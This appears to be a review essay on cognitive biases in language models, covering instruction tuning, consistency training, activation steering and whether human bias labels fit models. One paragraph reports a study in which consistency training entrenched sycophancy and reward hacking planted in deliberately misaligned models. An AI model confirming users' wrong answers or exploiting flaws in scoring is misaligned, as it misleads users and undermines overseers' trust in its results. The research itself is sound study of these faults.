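The certainty effect is an extra attraction to guaranteed outcomes. Suppose someone prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Multiplying both probabilities by four gives an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. A person who puts a fixed value on each sum of money should still prefer the $4,000 option, but many people switch to the certain $3,000.

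Belief bias means judging an argument by its conclusion instead of its logic. The argument "All diamonds are gems, and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid because the transparent gems might not include any diamonds. It seems valid because its conclusion is true. On the scale below, 0 means no bias and 1 means maximum bias.

| Base model and trained version | Certainty effect | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
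|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci and DaVinci-003 | 0.00 and 0.67 | 0.04 and 0.65 |
| T5 and Flan-T5 | 0.09 and 0.17 | 0.03 and 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.03 and 0.29 | 0.05 and 0.31 |

All the scores rose, although the change in the certainty effect between T5 and Flan-T5 was not statistically significant. The base models' low scores do not mean they make better decisions. In the decoy test, GPT-3 DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, regardless of what the options were, so the decoy could hardly affect its choice. In the logic test, accuracy and belief bias rose together across the three GPT-3 models. Training may have made the models more responsive to the question, including the misleading part. However, GPT-4 was more accurate than DaVinci-003 and less prone to belief bias, so greater accuracy does not have to come with more bias.

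To find the origin of these patterns, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later swapped instruction data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, they trained each model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and scored each resulting model on 32 biases. Similar biases among models that share a base would suggest that pretraining determines them, while similar biases among models that share instruction data would suggest that the instruction data does.

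The models grouped mainly by base model. On a standard clustering measure, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by base model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained by other developers showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that the base model matters more than the choice between these instruction datasets. The clusters are weak, though, since 0.104 is much closer to 0 than to 1. T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, so pretraining data may not be the cause. The two studies are compatible because instruction training may bring out tendencies that the base model already has, and two ordinary datasets may bring out much the same ones. Neither dataset was designed to remove biases, so the result does not rule out removing them with later training.

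### Training a model to agree with itself

Some researchers train models directly for consistency. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) had models answer between 4 and 15 versions of each question. If a model gave the same answer to more than half of the versions, that answer became the training target for all of them. Otherwise, the method skipped the question. A second part of the training moved the model's uncertain and minority responses towards its confident majority responses. The researchers never gave the model the correct answers.

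Across 11 sets of classification questions, agreement rose by an average of 11.6% and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 8.9%. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one set and tested on another, agreement improved in 64 of 80 combinations. An earlier method that pulled all versions towards their average slightly reduced agreement in the same tests. Training towards the majority answer works because that answer is usually right on questions like these. But if nine of 15 versions give a wrong answer, the training pushes the other six towards it. When a question asks for advice and has no correct answer, the majority answer is only the more common one.

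*Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the same problem, rewarding smaller differences between answers to equivalent prompts. *Position* (2026) argues that consistency should be an explicit training goal, but that a model should ignore a user's background only when it is irrelevant to the question. Someone has to decide which prompts count as equivalent, and wrongly treating prompts as equivalent would train the model to ignore useful information.

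Bias-augmented consistency training is the method best suited to framing effects. The model first answers a clean prompt, which contains no biasing cue, such as a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 (7). It then learns to give the same answer when the user suggests 14. Developers could use the same method for anchors and badges, since these are easy to delete to make a clean prompt. Gain and loss wordings are harder because neither is the clean version, although a prompt that states both probabilities could serve as one.

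Consistency training can also make a fault more common. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods, including this one, on 108 models they had trained to misbehave. These included versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and gpt-oss-20B. All seven methods increased sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer) more often than they reduced it, and it fell in only 12 to 42% of cases, depending on the method. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of cases.

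A method that generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one spreads a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and suppresses the fault if they are less likely to. Africa and Mani found that training a model on its own answers, even without selecting among them, explained much of the improvement in the less stable faults. Their models had planted faults, so the percentages may not apply to commercial models. The problem is more general, though, because a model can repeat the same mistake across its answers.

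### Changing the model's internal values

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to suppress biases while a model was running. They gave it prompts that encouraged a bias and matching prompts that discouraged it, and recorded its internal values at each layer. The average difference between the two gives a direction v. During later runs, they replaced the values h at one layer with

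h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and checked the side effects on 25 other tests, including medical questions and reasoning. The reductions below are averages over both models.

| Kind of bias | Fall in biased answers | Qwen's change on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as anchoring | 27.9% | −19.0 points |
| Information processing, such as order in comparisons | 28.4% | −10.8 points |
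| Social stereotypes | 29.7% | −0.3 points |
| Response habits, such as picking the first option | 26.0% | −1.1 points |

Llama lost less than 1 point on average. Qwen lost 19 points of general ability, which is a very large loss for removing about a quarter of the biased judgements.

The controls also cast doubt on how precisely the method targets a bias. Pushing the internal values in a random direction also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one kind of bias worked almost as well on the others. The method may therefore work largely by disturbing the model. Huang and colleagues also searched 93 combinations of strength and layer for each model and kind of bias, with only 100 samples per kind, so the best results are probably partly due to luck.

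Instructions required fewer resources but were unreliable. In tests that also included GPT-4o-mini, telling models to set bias aside raised a measure of position independence by 40.5% on opinion questions but lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement tasks. A developer would need to test such an instruction on each kind of decision before relying on it.

### Are these human biases?

Taken literally, the claim that models have human cognitive biases means that the same manipulation affects both models and people, in the same direction, by a similar amount and for the same reason. The evidence for each of these conditions is weaker than for the one before it.

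Many manipulations from psychology affect models. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, all 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were more likely to choose premium products after cues that suggested buying for pleasure than after cues that suggested a practical need, on average more than twice as likely. Calling the purchase a treat raised premium choices by 248%, and paying with a gift card raised them by 36%. But models also react to details with no obvious counterpart in human psychology, such as the punctuation between a label and its text, which tests based on a list of human biases would miss.

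Models' biases often run in the same direction as people's, but not always. In Kraishan's data, all seven models showed anchoring in the same direction as people. Framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias were reversed in all seven, although only the framing reversal was statistically reliable. Even that result is uncertain because the scoring may contain a sign error. Contrary to that reversal, loss wording pushed models in the same direction as people in Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenarios.

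Older models also made mistakes that people rarely make. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave 12 classic reasoning tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, ten times each. In every model, most wrong answers differed from the usual human error. That error made up about 37% of Claude 2's mistakes, the highest share of any model, and none of Llama 2 70B's.

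In one task, a contestant on a game show picks one of three doors and can switch after the host opens another. Llama 2 7B wrote that the contestant would lose by staying and win by switching, and then concluded that it made no difference. People also tend to get this puzzle wrong, but they don't usually contradict themselves this way. The models also often gave different answers when asked the same question again. GPT-4 reached the correct answer with sound reasoning 69% of the time, so the errors were already becoming less common.

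How close the models' effects are in size to people's depends heavily on the task. In the basket game, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and o3 accepted defaults about as often as people did. In the gambling study, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest to people's choices among the leading models, with a correlation of only 0.42. The reasoning models were even less like people, whose choices barely correlated with the higher expected value (0.14). Ge and colleagues chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value, which widens this gap. Each person also answered only six questions, so sampling error lowers the correlations somewhat. Comparing one half of the participants with the other would show how high a correlation any model could reach.

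Fitting prospect theory to the same choices makes models look more human than they are. The parameter for attitude to risk was 0.87 for people and between 0.79 and 0.93 for the leading models. But the 95% interval for people ran from 0.32 to 3.59, and a different version of the formula gave 0.04. With estimates this uncertain, the match is only weak evidence that models and people weigh risks alike.

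The product-choice study is the best available test of a shared cause. It starts from a theory of how context affects human shoppers. Someone choosing between two jars of jam scores each one as

value = a × quality − b × price

where a and b are the weights the shopper gives to quality and price. In a farm shop, the shopper thinks of jam as a luxury, which raises a relative to b. In a convenience store, jam is a staple, and b matters more. A cue that suggests buying for pleasure should therefore make shoppers more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price.

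The researchers varied the premium product's price and description to measure how sensitive the models were to price and quality. They had usable data for ten models and five kinds of cue. Both sensitivities changed in the predicted direction in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue, close to the 25% expected if each had moved up or down at random. Both changed in the opposite direction in 12%, and only one changed as predicted in the rest. The models bought more premium products, as people would, but mostly not because they reweighted price and quality as the theory predicts.

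One part of the theory, that shoppers classify a purchase by its resemblance to earlier ones, fit the results better. Seven Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models read eight example purchases before a question that had no cue of its own. They chose the premium product 74% of the time when all eight examples suggested buying for pleasure, and 49% of the time when all eight suggested practical needs. However, a general tendency to continue the theme of a prompt would produce the same result. The study also took its human pattern from theory and earlier experiments instead of asking people the same questions, so the evidence for a different cause is no stronger than the theory.

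### The case for the human names, and the case against

The best argument for using the names of human biases is that they describe behaviour without requiring any particular cause. An anchoring index of 0.4 describes the same shift whether the estimates came from students or from software. The names also connect researchers to decades of experimental designs, including controls they might not have thought of. Researchers have used those designs to find real faults in models, such as GPT-4o-mini's advice changing with the wording of a probability. A partly shared origin is also plausible, since models are pretrained on human writing, which reflects people's habits of judgement.

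The best argument against using the names of human biases for these effects is that people infer more from the names than the behavior they describe. An auditor who expects a model to be swayed in the same direction as people could miss an equally large shift the other way. The names also suggest remedies. If anchoring comes from hasty intuition, more thinking should help, but Kraishan found no reliable benefit. The names also encourage companies to use models as stand-ins for customers, although the simulated people in the study by Peng and colleagues did not show the decoy effect that the real people did.

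The case against using the name of a bias is stronger when someone uses it to explain or predict a model's behaviour than when it only identifies a test. For example, "GPT-4.1 shows a gain-loss framing effect in these four scenarios" is useful and checkable. "GPT-4.1 is loss-averse" implies that the model weighs losses more heavily than gains, and a shift between two wordings is not enough to establish that.
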